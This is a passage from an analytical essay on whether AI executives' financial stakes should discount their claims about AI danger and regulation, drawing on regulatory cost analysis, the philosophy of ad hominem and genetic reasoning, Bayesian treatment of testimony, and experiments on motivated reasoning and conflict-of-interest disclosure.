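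There are reasons not to read too much into the delay. Smaller research projects continued during it, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company had also raised its money by then, but that timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei talked about slowing down in order to sell shares, since the costliest step came after the sale.

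Amodei had answered the general charge in October, in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Amodei's examples of decisions that had hurt the company in some way, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, clashing with the Department of War and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei added that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. Calvin gave counterexamples, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to stop by itself if it could not show that the risks were under control.

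### Who pays for the rules

If Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out, the rules it supports should cost those competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and that is easier to check than anyone's motives.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed in 2025, puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Smaller companies that train equally large models have lighter duties, and ordinary startups that build products on other companies' models have none. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the September quarter.

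Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic also supported, likewise applies above $500 million of revenue. At its September pace, Anthropic's annual revenue is 136 times that threshold. If complying with such a law cost each covered company $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its revenue, a company just over the threshold would pay 4%, and a company with revenue of $400 million would pay nothing.

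The startups that Sacks worried about are exempt, and if anything the law gives them a small advantage over Anthropic. A medium-sized challenger that has just crossed the law's threshold has the most to complain about. Large competitors that used to publish less about safety also have more new work to do than Anthropic. That could give Anthropic a small commercial benefit, but a company that wanted to keep startups out would have no reason to support the exemption.

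Amodei has since proposed different rules. In June 2026 he called for compulsory outside tests of every model above a computing-power threshold, whatever the developer's revenue, and for the government to have the power to block releases. Sacks called a related plan for a federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line to be tested. A queue would hurt a newcomer more than an established company. A laboratory that spends $100 million a month and has no product yet would lose $300 million during a 90-day wait, whereas Anthropic could go on selling Claude. Open models might face a further problem, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

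On the other hand, some of Amodei's November proposals would mainly restrict the leading companies. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would most slow the company furthest ahead in automating research, which by Anthropic's own account may well be Anthropic. He would limit the law to companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, whose AI video startup Argil would probably be exempt, still objects that large companies would write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. Le Pogam has a point about the details. Amodei would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but he has not proposed any thresholds, and companies with many lawyers would have the most influence over where they are set.

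Anthropic's record on state laws is also mixed. A draft federal bill that it shared with Congress leaked in October, and Mowshowitz thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Large companies often seek a single weak national law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed both points but doubted that the proposed tests and audits would have any real force. If he is right, the requirements would do little for safety, and they would cost the largest companies almost nothing because those companies already run such tests.

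### What each theory predicts

A commercial explanation is useful only if it predicts something that sincere concern does not. The table sets out some candidates.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing | Warnings stress the product's power and leave out the company's own failures | Amodei described failures at Anthropic |
| Marketing | Warnings grow louder when the company has something to sell | The September essay came before the listing, but the prospectus played down the danger |
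| Capture | The company backs only rules that cost competitors more than itself | State laws exempt startups; compulsory tests would burden newcomers; the waiting period would burden leaders |
| Capture | The company wants a mild federal law to replace stricter state laws | Anthropic backed state laws, then drafted a bill that would override many, then opposed a broad override |
| Capture | The company never gives up a lead unless competitors must do the same | The prospectus fits; the six-week delay does not |

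The marketing theory may explain the tone of some announcements, but not the content of the most damaging ones. The capture theory explains more, particularly about compulsory testing and the leaked bill, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic would support exemptions for startups or delay its own model.

### Explaining haste and caution by the same shares

People cite the founders' shares to explain both why Anthropic builds so quickly and why Amodei wants everyone to slow down. Both explanations can be true. Suppose two rival laboratories each earn $10 billion a year if both hold back and $6 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer a rule that made them hold back. A purely selfish owner would therefore race today while lobbying for a common limit. Under such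 a limit, Anthropic could also move computers from research to serving paying customers without falling behind.

But a sincerely worried executive might behave the same way. If slowing down alone only lets a less careful company take the lead, that executive would also keep building while asking for a rule that binds everyone. The position in the prospectus is therefore weak evidence of motive.

Suppose someone thinks profit and conviction are equally likely to explain Amodei's position. If he would call for a joint slowdown in either case, hearing him do so doesn't change the odds. A unilateral delay is more informative. If one in ten profit-driven executives would delay a model by six weeks while competitors kept releasing theirs, compared with five in ten of those acting from conviction, the delay lowers the probability of a profit motive from 50% to 17%. Someone who thinks the company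 gave up little in those six weeks and gained publicity might say four in ten instead of one, which gives 44%. These figures are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends on how much the company gave up by delaying, which can't be determined from the size of Amodei's shareholding.

Executives' own shares also do very little to explain their differing views on a slowdown. Zuckerberg also has a large stake in his company, yet he hinted that a joint slowdown was unnecessary. Market position could explain why he and Amodei disagree, since freezing the race would help the leading companies and hurt those behind. But Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, although Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI to be well ahead of their companies. A critic could answer that both men's companies profit from Anthropic's growth, but that explanation relies mainly on contracts between companies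 rather than the executives' personal shares.

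## The view that a motive does not refute a position

A more basic objection to arguing from financial stakes comes from philosophy. Even if a critic proved that an executive opposes a slowdown only because of money, that would not show whether a slowdown is a good idea.

### The origin of a belief and the case for it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but experiments can still show that the idea is right. In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" (how someone came to hold a belief) from the "context of justification" (what supports it). Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, writes that philosophers have widely accepted this distinction since at least that year.

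A financial stake is part of how someone came to hold a belief, but it does not settle whether the belief is true. For example, people often claim that a company that slows down alone will hand its lead to a less careful competitor. Whether that is true depends on how far behind the competitors are and how they would behave if they took the lead. The claim is no stronger or weaker coming from an executive with $20 billion of shares than from a graduate student with none.

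C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books, invented the word "Bulverism" for explaining how someone came to be wrong without first showing that they are. He first wrote about it in a magazine in 1941 and published a longer version in 1944. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells Lewis's story of the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he need never refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

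Lewis gave the example of a bank balance. If he does his accounts and believes he has a lot of money, a friend may suspect wishful thinking, but the friend has to check the sums to find out whether he is right, because studying his psychology won't reveal the balance. The wish is relevant only if the sums are wrong, in which case it may help explain the mistake.

Lewis also worried that each side can use the method against the other. Sacks can say that Amodei warns about AI because his company profits from warnings, and Amodei's supporters can reply that Sacks is a venture capitalist. Both remarks may be true, but hearing them doesn't help a listener judge whether the models are dangerous.

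### What a charge of bias can do

A circumstantial ad hominem rejects a claim because of the speaker's situation or interests, without examining the reasons given for it. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who spent much of his career studying personal attacks in argument, preferred to call this the "bias type" and to keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency, but textbooks often use the word for both. He did not think that every mention of an interest was a fallacy. According to Scientific American, he regarded fallacies of this kind as corruptions of good arguments.

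Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider Bob's remark useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job. But they warn that people easily overestimate such a remark and treat it as settling the argument.

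If Wilma had taken the other side and called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could still have attacked her by asking why she was helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out to them in 1991. AI executives often face it. When they say that a model is safe, critics answer that they are selling it, and when they say that AI might kill everyone, critics ask why they are building it.

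Their solution is that the charge shifts the burden of proof but doesn't end the discussion. Wilma now has to answer Bob's charge, which she can do by citing, for instance, an independent agency's investigation. Bob goes too far if he says that a coal director can never be objective, because then no evidence she offers could count. This is called "poisoning the well", and Krabbe and Walton always count it as a fallacy in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement.

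Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, thinks that even this concedes too much to the textbooks. In his view, hardly anyone argues that a claim must be false because the speaker profits from it, and people who point out the profit mean that the audience should be careful. One of his examples is a 2005 talk by Howard Barker, a Canadian government climate researcher, who claimed on a slide that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Barker replied "Exactly!" when Hitchcock later suggested that the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely.

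But when someone at the talk asked Barker what to conclude from the slide, he said that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". This claim is stronger than a warning to look closely, and an audience that accepts it may not look at all. Hitchcock may be right that few people commit the fallacy outright, but listeners may still take a reason for caution as sufficient and not examine the critics' position.

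### Arguments and testimony

Lewis's bank example works because the friend can see the accounts. Suppose instead that Lewis asks the friend for a loan, says he has plenty of money in the bank and refuses to show a statement. The friend then has to decide whether to believe him, so it matters a great deal that Lewis wants the loan.

The best reply to the philosophers' objection is to distinguish arguments from testimony. The quality of an argument depends on its premises and logic, regardless of who makes it, but testimony that the listener cannot check is only as reliable as the witness. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* makes this distinction, noting that a liar's testimony deserves little credit but that whether someone is a liar is irrelevant to whether their argument is valid.

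In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes reasoning that infers a belief's likely truth from the best explanation of why someone holds it. If an engineer believes that a bridge passed inspection, the most likely explanation is usually that it did. Facts about the belief's causes can undermine this reasoning. If she gets a bonus when the bridge opens on time, the bonus is a second possible explanation for her belief, which makes the belief weaker evidence that the bridge passed.

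Typical claims by AI executives fall on both sides of the line, and some combine the two.

| Claim | Kind | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "If we slow down alone, a less careful rival takes the lead" | Argument | Compare the companies' released models and safety records |
| "This law would not hurt startups" | Argument | Read the law's thresholds and estimate the costs |
| "AGI is close" | Both | Check public test results, but take unreleased models on trust |
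| "Our internal tests found nothing alarming" | Testimony | Ask for the data or for an outside test |
| "We delayed this model because of safety" | Testimony | Look for internal documents or accounts from staff |
| "I am not doing this for the money" | Testimony | Compare it with past choices that cost the speaker money |

Pointing to an executive's shares is a poor reply to the two arguments at the top of the table but a reasonable one to the testimony at the bottom. If the company publishes its test data or lets outsiders repeat the tests, others can check that testimony, and the executive's shares matter much less.

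Courts already distinguish a person's motive from the merits of their position. Lawyers may question a witness's reliability, and judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, as Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* notes. Nobody has to show that a judge who withdraws would have ruled wrongly. The court gives the case to someone else because the parties cannot see how she would have reached her decision.

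### How much to discount a statement

Probability theory offers one way to measure how much a stake weakens testimony. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes measuring an argument's strength by how far it should change a rational listener's belief. For testimony, the listener needs to know how often the speaker would make the statement if it were true and how often if it were false. A financial stake would make the speaker more likely to err or lie in one direction than in the other, an asymmetry that *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, notes can occur in witnesses.

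Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a release is safe. A speaker with no stake calls a safe release "safe" 90% of the time and a dangerous one "safe" 20% of the time. After this speaker says "safe", Bayes's rule gives the probability that the release is safe:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 82%.

A speaker with a large stake says "safe" more readily, 98% of the time when the release is safe and 70% of the time when it is dangerous:

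(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 58%.

If half of 100 releases are dangerous, and a speaker with a stake approves 49 of the safe ones and 35 of the dangerous ones, the speaker's approval is only weak evidence that a release is safe. This is true for the listener whether the 35 wrong approvals are lies or sincere errors.

Even so, hearing "safe" from the speaker with a stake makes the claim a little more likely to be true, as long as the speaker says "safe" even slightly more often when it is true. At worst, the speaker calls everything safe, so the statement gives no information and the odds stay even. A motive to say something can make the statement worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the opposite more likely. Someone who becomes more confident that there was a leak because an oil company denied it needs a further reason, such as the company's record of denying only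 real leaks.

Warnings, by contrast, are more reliable when they come from the speaker with a stake. Of the 100 releases, the speaker with no stake calls 45 unsafe, and 40 of those are dangerous, or 89%. The speaker with a stake calls only 16 unsafe, but 15 of those are dangerous, or 94%. A statement against interest, meaning a claim that would harm the speaker's interests if others believed it, can therefore be stronger evidence than the same statement from a neutral person. The neutral speaker is still the better adviser overall, because a listener who always believed the neutral speaker would be wrong about 15 of the 100 releases, compared with 36 for the speaker with a stake.

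A warning carries extra weight only if the speaker almost never raises a false alarm. If warnings are also profitable, as in the marketing and capture theories, the speaker has a reason to raise false ones. Suppose the speaker now calls 20% of safe releases unsafe, up from 2%, and 50% of dangerous ones, up from 30%.

| Speaker | Says "safe": chance of safety | Says "unsafe": chance of danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
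| No stake | 82% | 89% |
| Stake in releasing | 58% | 94% |
| Stake in releasing, and warnings also pay | 62% | 71% |

The warning is now much weaker evidence than the neutral speaker's. A far smaller change would be enough to remove its advantage. If the speaker still warns about 30% of dangerous releases, the advantage disappears once false alarms rise from 2% of safe releases to just under 4%. Nobody can measure an executive's false alarm rate that precisely, so anyone who claims that a warning is especially credible because it was costly needs evidence of the cost.

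### The critics' own interests

People who warn about AI for a living also have interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its leading figures, made that case in a book. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that openly aims to speed up AI, published an essay attacking the book, and a reader suggested that the founders' financial interests had shaped their view. Another reader replied that MIRI reportedly paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors might leave if the two men said the danger was small.

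Participants then argued mostly about money instead of the book, which is the kind of problem Lewis described. One participant complained that he could find only one comment on the essay's substance.

The exchange did help show how to measure a financial incentive, which is the difference between what a person would have if they kept a view and what they would have if they dropped it. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, and his defenders said he could easily go back and earn more. If so, his salary gives him little financial reason to believe in the danger. The difference may be enormous for a Mechanize founder, who could become a billionaire if the company succeeds. Even a modest salary could matter a lot to a campaigner with no other career.

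Yudkowsky replied that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that the safety problem might have to be solved too. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not finish in time. The first change put his funding at risk, which is good evidence that money did not cause the belief. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show that his present donors would stay if he became more optimistic.

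The Bayes example also applies to critics, with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. Suppose a campaigner calls 98% of dangerous releases and 70% of safe ones unsafe. A verdict of "unsafe" then raises the probability of danger to only 58%, but a verdict of "safe" raises the probability of safety to 94%. If MIRI said that a new model was harmless, that would be more reassuring than the same statement from the company selling it. As with executives, none of this affects the campaigner's arguments, which anyone can read and test.

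### Motives other than money

Money is only one of the things that can bias a judgment. Krabbe and Walton imagine a politician who argues for using force in the Gulf crisis of 1990. His opponent could say that he is following his party, that he will gain votes, or that he has just bought shares in an arms manufacturer. Each charge would make his judgment suspect in much the same way.

AI executives have similar motives. Someone with no shares may want to be the person who built the first superhuman AI, or may have told friends and employees for 20 years that it would benefit humanity. Researchers who think a release is premature may still trust colleagues who disagree, or dislike letting them down. A founder of Mechanize argued in the same online exchange that people's social circles influence them far more than money does. He pointed out that many billionaires support higher taxes, which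 he thought made sense because one person's advocacy is very unlikely to change their own tax bill.

That argument applies better to commentators than to executives. A columnist's opinion about deployment speed will hardly affect the value of her pension, but a chief executive who delays a model may lose a lot of money that week. So the financial incentive is probably weaker for people who only talk about AI than for those who decide when to release it.

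If motives other than money count as sources of bias, the charge of bias becomes easier to make and therefore less informative. In the Slate Star Codex blog post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander observes that anyone can find a bias behind either side of any issue. People might support a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike new technology. Critics of AI companies may focus on money because it is the strongest influence, but perhaps also because they can count an executive's shares from a filing and have no such record of his desire for fame.

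### Earlier views and agreement from outsiders

Executives accused of motivated reasoning often reply that they held their views before they had any money at stake. The Mechanize founder pointed to hundreds of posts and comments since at least 2023 in which he had doubted the arguments for AI risk, and said he had not planned to start an AI company until shortly before he founded one. If the record is accurate, his shares in the company cannot have caused his original belief.

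If someone stated a position before they had a financial stake in it, the early statement is a better answer to "you only came to think this because of the money" than to "you would have changed your mind by now without it", because the stake might still keep them from changing their mind. The early statement also doesn't rule out the influence of status or ideology, which may have been there from the start.

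Agreement from people without a stake is usually more helpful, because it gives the listener evidence that does not depend on the executive. In the Bayes example, hearing an executive say "safe" raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 58%. If a neutral evaluator independently says "safe" too, it rises to 86%. The evaluator alone would have raised it to 82%, so the executive's word adds only four points.

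An evaluator needs independent information about the company as well as financial independence from it. Someone who owns no shares but has read only the company's summary of its tests is largely repeating what the company says. Outsiders can also share a bias, for example if they all trained with the same people or depend on the same donor, so ten endorsements from them may be little stronger as evidence than one.

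### When the charge is warranted

Slate Star Codex considers it fair to raise a bias when that tells people something surprising, when someone can put a number on it or when there is a less biased source to consult. Together with the points above, that suggests five questions for anyone about to accuse an executive of motivated reasoning:

1. Is the executive's claim testimony? If it is an argument, has the critic found a mistake in it?
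2. Would the critic have cited the same shares if the executive had said the opposite? If so, the shares do not explain the statement.
3. Is there evidence besides the stake, such as a view that shifted when the holding did, or a double standard in how the executive treated good and bad test results?
4. Do informed people without a stake disagree with the executive?
5. Would the critic accept the charge against an ally with as much to gain?

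The question Musk's lawyer asked Brockman in May, about being $30 billion richer, partly passes this test. Brockman was testifying about his own motives, which nobody else can observe, and the size of his stake was new information. But the lawyer might not have accepted the same charge against Musk, who ran a competing AI company. The stake was a good reason to check Brockman's account against documents from the time.

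## Whether a stake changes what people sincerely believe

Wanting something to be true is usually not enough to make a person believe it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed several decades of psychology experiments and concluded that people also need a justification that seems reasonable to them. Someone who wants a particular answer tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the answer only if the attempt succeeds. The bias enters during the search for reasons, when people recall facts that support the answer they want and overlook others they know. Because they looked for reasons, they feel they have been objective.

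In experiments that Kunda describes, researchers told some students that extraversion leads to academic success and told others that introversion does. Students who heard that introversion helps were quicker to remember times when they had been shy, and they rated themselves as less outgoing. But the extraverts among them still thought of themselves as much more outgoing than the introverts did. In a 1959 experiment, people who had described a boring task as exciting persuaded themselves to like it mildly, but far less than they had claimed to. They later rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a baseline of about −0.45.

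How far a wish can shift a belief depends partly on how vague the question is. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings, but this tendency shrinks when researchers define the trait. Wishful thinking can affect a judgment about whether an AI model is safe enough to release much more than a judgment about whether it scored above 80% on a fixed test.

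### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

If a stake affects how people read evidence, it should influence them more if they know about it while reading. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). According to Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. They predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

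They then bargained in pairs for up to 30 minutes. Every $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 in real money, and both sides paid "legal fees" for each five minutes without a deal. If they reached no agreement in that time, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the testimony, and the others only after making their predictions. Bargaining failed in 28% of the pairs who knew their side first and in 6% of the others. By the time they bargained, both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so a wish for more money alone cannot explain the difference. People who knew their side first apparently read the testimony in that side's favor and then found the other side's offers unreasonable.

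The true effect is probably smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side first were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to no effect. They still consider the replication a success, partly because participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the fall in settlements. The replication therefore supports the original explanation more strongly than the original effect size.

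*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to financial advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which one they chose. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who had already evaluated them privately. Learning about it early also changed their beliefs about the investments. Advisers still gave biased advice when they had only a slight excuse for it, but not when they had none. Advisers who simply wanted the commission would have taken it in every version of the experiment, so the result fits Kunda's account better than one based on lying.

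In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had participants negotiate to avoid a strike that would cost both sides money. The more participants' ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side, the longer the strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute made their views of fairness more self-serving, presumably because it gave each side more facts to choose from.

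Real negotiators show a similar pattern. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side's representatives listed the school districts they considered comparable to their own, and the lists tended to favor the side that made them. But as Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically, and the study was not an experiment.

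### Paying people to be accurate

Participants may know the unbiased answer but report the one that suits them. Experimenters can test this by asking for a private answer and paying for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, did so with 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients on its value, then each gave the experimenter a private estimate. The experimenter told them to be as impartial as possible in this estimate and offered an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

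The sellers' agents privately valued the company at almost twice what the buyers' agents did. In a further experiment with another 112 people, all agents received a fixed $9, so they had nothing to gain from a high or low price. The gap was still large. Agents in both experiments knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much.

| Experiment | Buyers' agents, private value | Sellers' agents, private value | Gap | Gap that agents thought their roles had caused |
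| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' pay varied | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million | About $1.0 million |
| Agents' pay fixed | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million | About $1.8 million |

In the second of these experiments, agents could bet on their own accuracy. Of these agents, 57% bet that their answers were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. People who had consciously shaded their answers would have had reason not to take that bet.

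In the first experiment, some agents had a fixed fee, others earned more as the price moved in their client's favor, and a third group depended on the client to reward them afterwards. The difference in pay had no detectable effect on their private estimates, which is the result that matters most for AI executives. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client distorted judgment more than money did. But only 56 agents took part, about nine for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. It shows that people can become biased without a financial stake, but not that a stake adds nothing.

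Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters, whereas laboratory participants are often students doing an unfamiliar task. At four international debating competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered surveys about 19 motions. The organizers assigned sides at random and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons surveyed thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

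Debaters were more likely to believe a statement if it helped their side. They also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which places the average debater on one side at roughly the 60th percentile of the other side. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, shifted only slightly. The average effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not noticeably reduce the effect.

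The researchers paid for accuracy with a formula under which honesty is the best policy. If R is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, a debater who reports a probability of r percent wins the prize with probability

w = 1 − (R − r/100)².

Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not reduce the bias in factual beliefs. Overconfidence in one's own side was somewhat lower with the larger prize, but the difference was not statistically significant.

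This is weaker evidence of sincerity than a tenfold increase in the prize suggests. Under the formula, a report that misses the debater's true belief by 6 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by 0.06², or 0.36 of a percentage point. With a €50 prize, a debater who knowingly exaggerated by 6 points out of team spirit would lose only 18 cents on average. Still, most debaters had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a private survey, and they didn't correct the bias when offered more money, which fits the results from Moore and colleagues.

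### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a serious objection to much of the research on motivated reasoning. Many studies, especially in politics, show the same evidence to two groups with different loyalties. If each group dismisses the evidence it dislikes, the researchers conclude that its wishes biased its judgment. But the groups usually also differ in their prior beliefs, and even someone with no preference about the answer should be more doubtful about evidence that contradicts what they had good reason to believe.

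Suppose a safety test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. An engineer who thought a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous should put the probability of danger at 80% after an alarm. An engineer who started at 10% should put it at only 31%, and could reasonably look for a fault in the test. To a critic, the second engineer would look like the executive in the earlier example who asked three colleagues to find flaws in an alarming evaluation, even though neither engineer wants a particular answer.

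Kunda reports that psychologists made a similar objection in the 1970s. The argument went on for years because either explanation could account for almost any experiment. In reply, she cited studies in which people changed their attitudes after acting against them, but only if they felt discomfort they could not blame on something else. A theory based only on prior beliefs would not predict that the discomfort mattered.

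Random assignment deals with the objection more directly. If chance decides who is the plaintiff, plaintiffs and defendants begin with the same beliefs on average, so a later difference must come from the assignment. The bargaining, investment and debating experiments all used random assignment. The experiments that vary when people learn of their side or commission go further, because the groups they compare end up with the same stake. The objection still applies to the survey of Pennsylvania negotiators, and it would also apply to a comparison of AI executives with university researchers, who may have chosen different careers because they already disagreed about the danger.

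However, random assignment doesn't show that people's wishes caused the difference. A debater who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side remembers more of them, and may forget how one-sided the search was. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect. Agents in the E-Settle experiments also saw their client's valuation before giving their own, which may have anchored their estimates, although the effect of the agent's role remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for this.

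Whether an executive's bias came from wishful thinking or from preparing one-sided arguments hardly matters when deciding whether to trust them, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Selling every share would probably not remove all the bias of an executive who still spent each week persuading customers and investors that the product was safe.

### Evidence from professions

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Age and years of experience made no difference.

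The auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of the consent form they signed included "Auditor independence and bias". They also had nothing at stake in their answers, so real clients might influence auditors more. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realizing the extent of it.

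Doctors and financial planners also seem to judge conflict-of-interest rules differently when the rules would apply to them. A study found motivated bias among doctors and a similar pattern among planners. Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that the idea for the study came from a hospital that was introducing such a policy. He heard the objections and wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about a different field.

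Medicine has far more data on sponsors. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. They did not generally have more of the methodological flaws that reviewers routinely check for.

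Sincere misjudgment is only one possible explanation. A company may test its most promising products, compare them with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and its employees could do all of this knowingly. The review also found that the conclusions of industry-funded studies agreed less often with their own results. That is closer to evidence of biased interpretation, but it could still reflect deliberate marketing. For AI companies, this matters mainly for published safety tests, where a favorable result can be technically sound and still mislead because of which tests the company chose to run.

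People's decisions with their own money can help separate sincere error from deceit. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong traced the home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked in mortgage securitization, the business of bundling home loans into investments, before the American housing market crashed. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who had no special connection to housing.

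A manager who secretly expected a housing crash could have sold a house or put off buying a bigger one. On average, the securitization managers did neither, and some groups aggressively increased their housing investments between 2004 and 2006. It is hard to see why they would do that if they knew prices were about to collapse, so most of the managers were probably sincere when they said the market was sound.

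But their sincerity doesn't show that their bonuses caused the mistake. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take those jobs. A manager could also have believed in the housing market as a whole while knowingly selling a bad bundle of loans, and home purchases would not reveal that kind of dishonesty.

Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study by David Huffman and colleagues that comes closer to observing the bias directly. It found that managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. Kunda's theory predicts this kind of selective memory, and an executive who has it would sincerely report a better record of judgment than the documents show.

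### Whether disclosure and other remedies work

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them, and public companies have to disclose their executives' holdings. Daylian Cain tested one shortcoming of disclosure with Loewenstein and Don Moore in a 2005 experiment. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they couldn't examine properly, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was too high, and some of those advisers had to disclose this.

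Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more inflated advice than advisers who kept it secret. The people they advised discounted the figures, but not by enough, so they did worse than people who weren't told about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers who expect to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and that those who have given fair warning may feel less of a duty to be honest.

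Later experiments had mixed results. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that disclosure could help if advisers were able to decline the conflict, because many preferred to have nothing to disclose. That may apply to a safety researcher who can choose between shares and cash. A founder can't easily avoid a stake in the company, so disclosure would mostly help outsiders decide how much to trust the founder. The coin experiment suggests that they would not discount the founder's claims enough.

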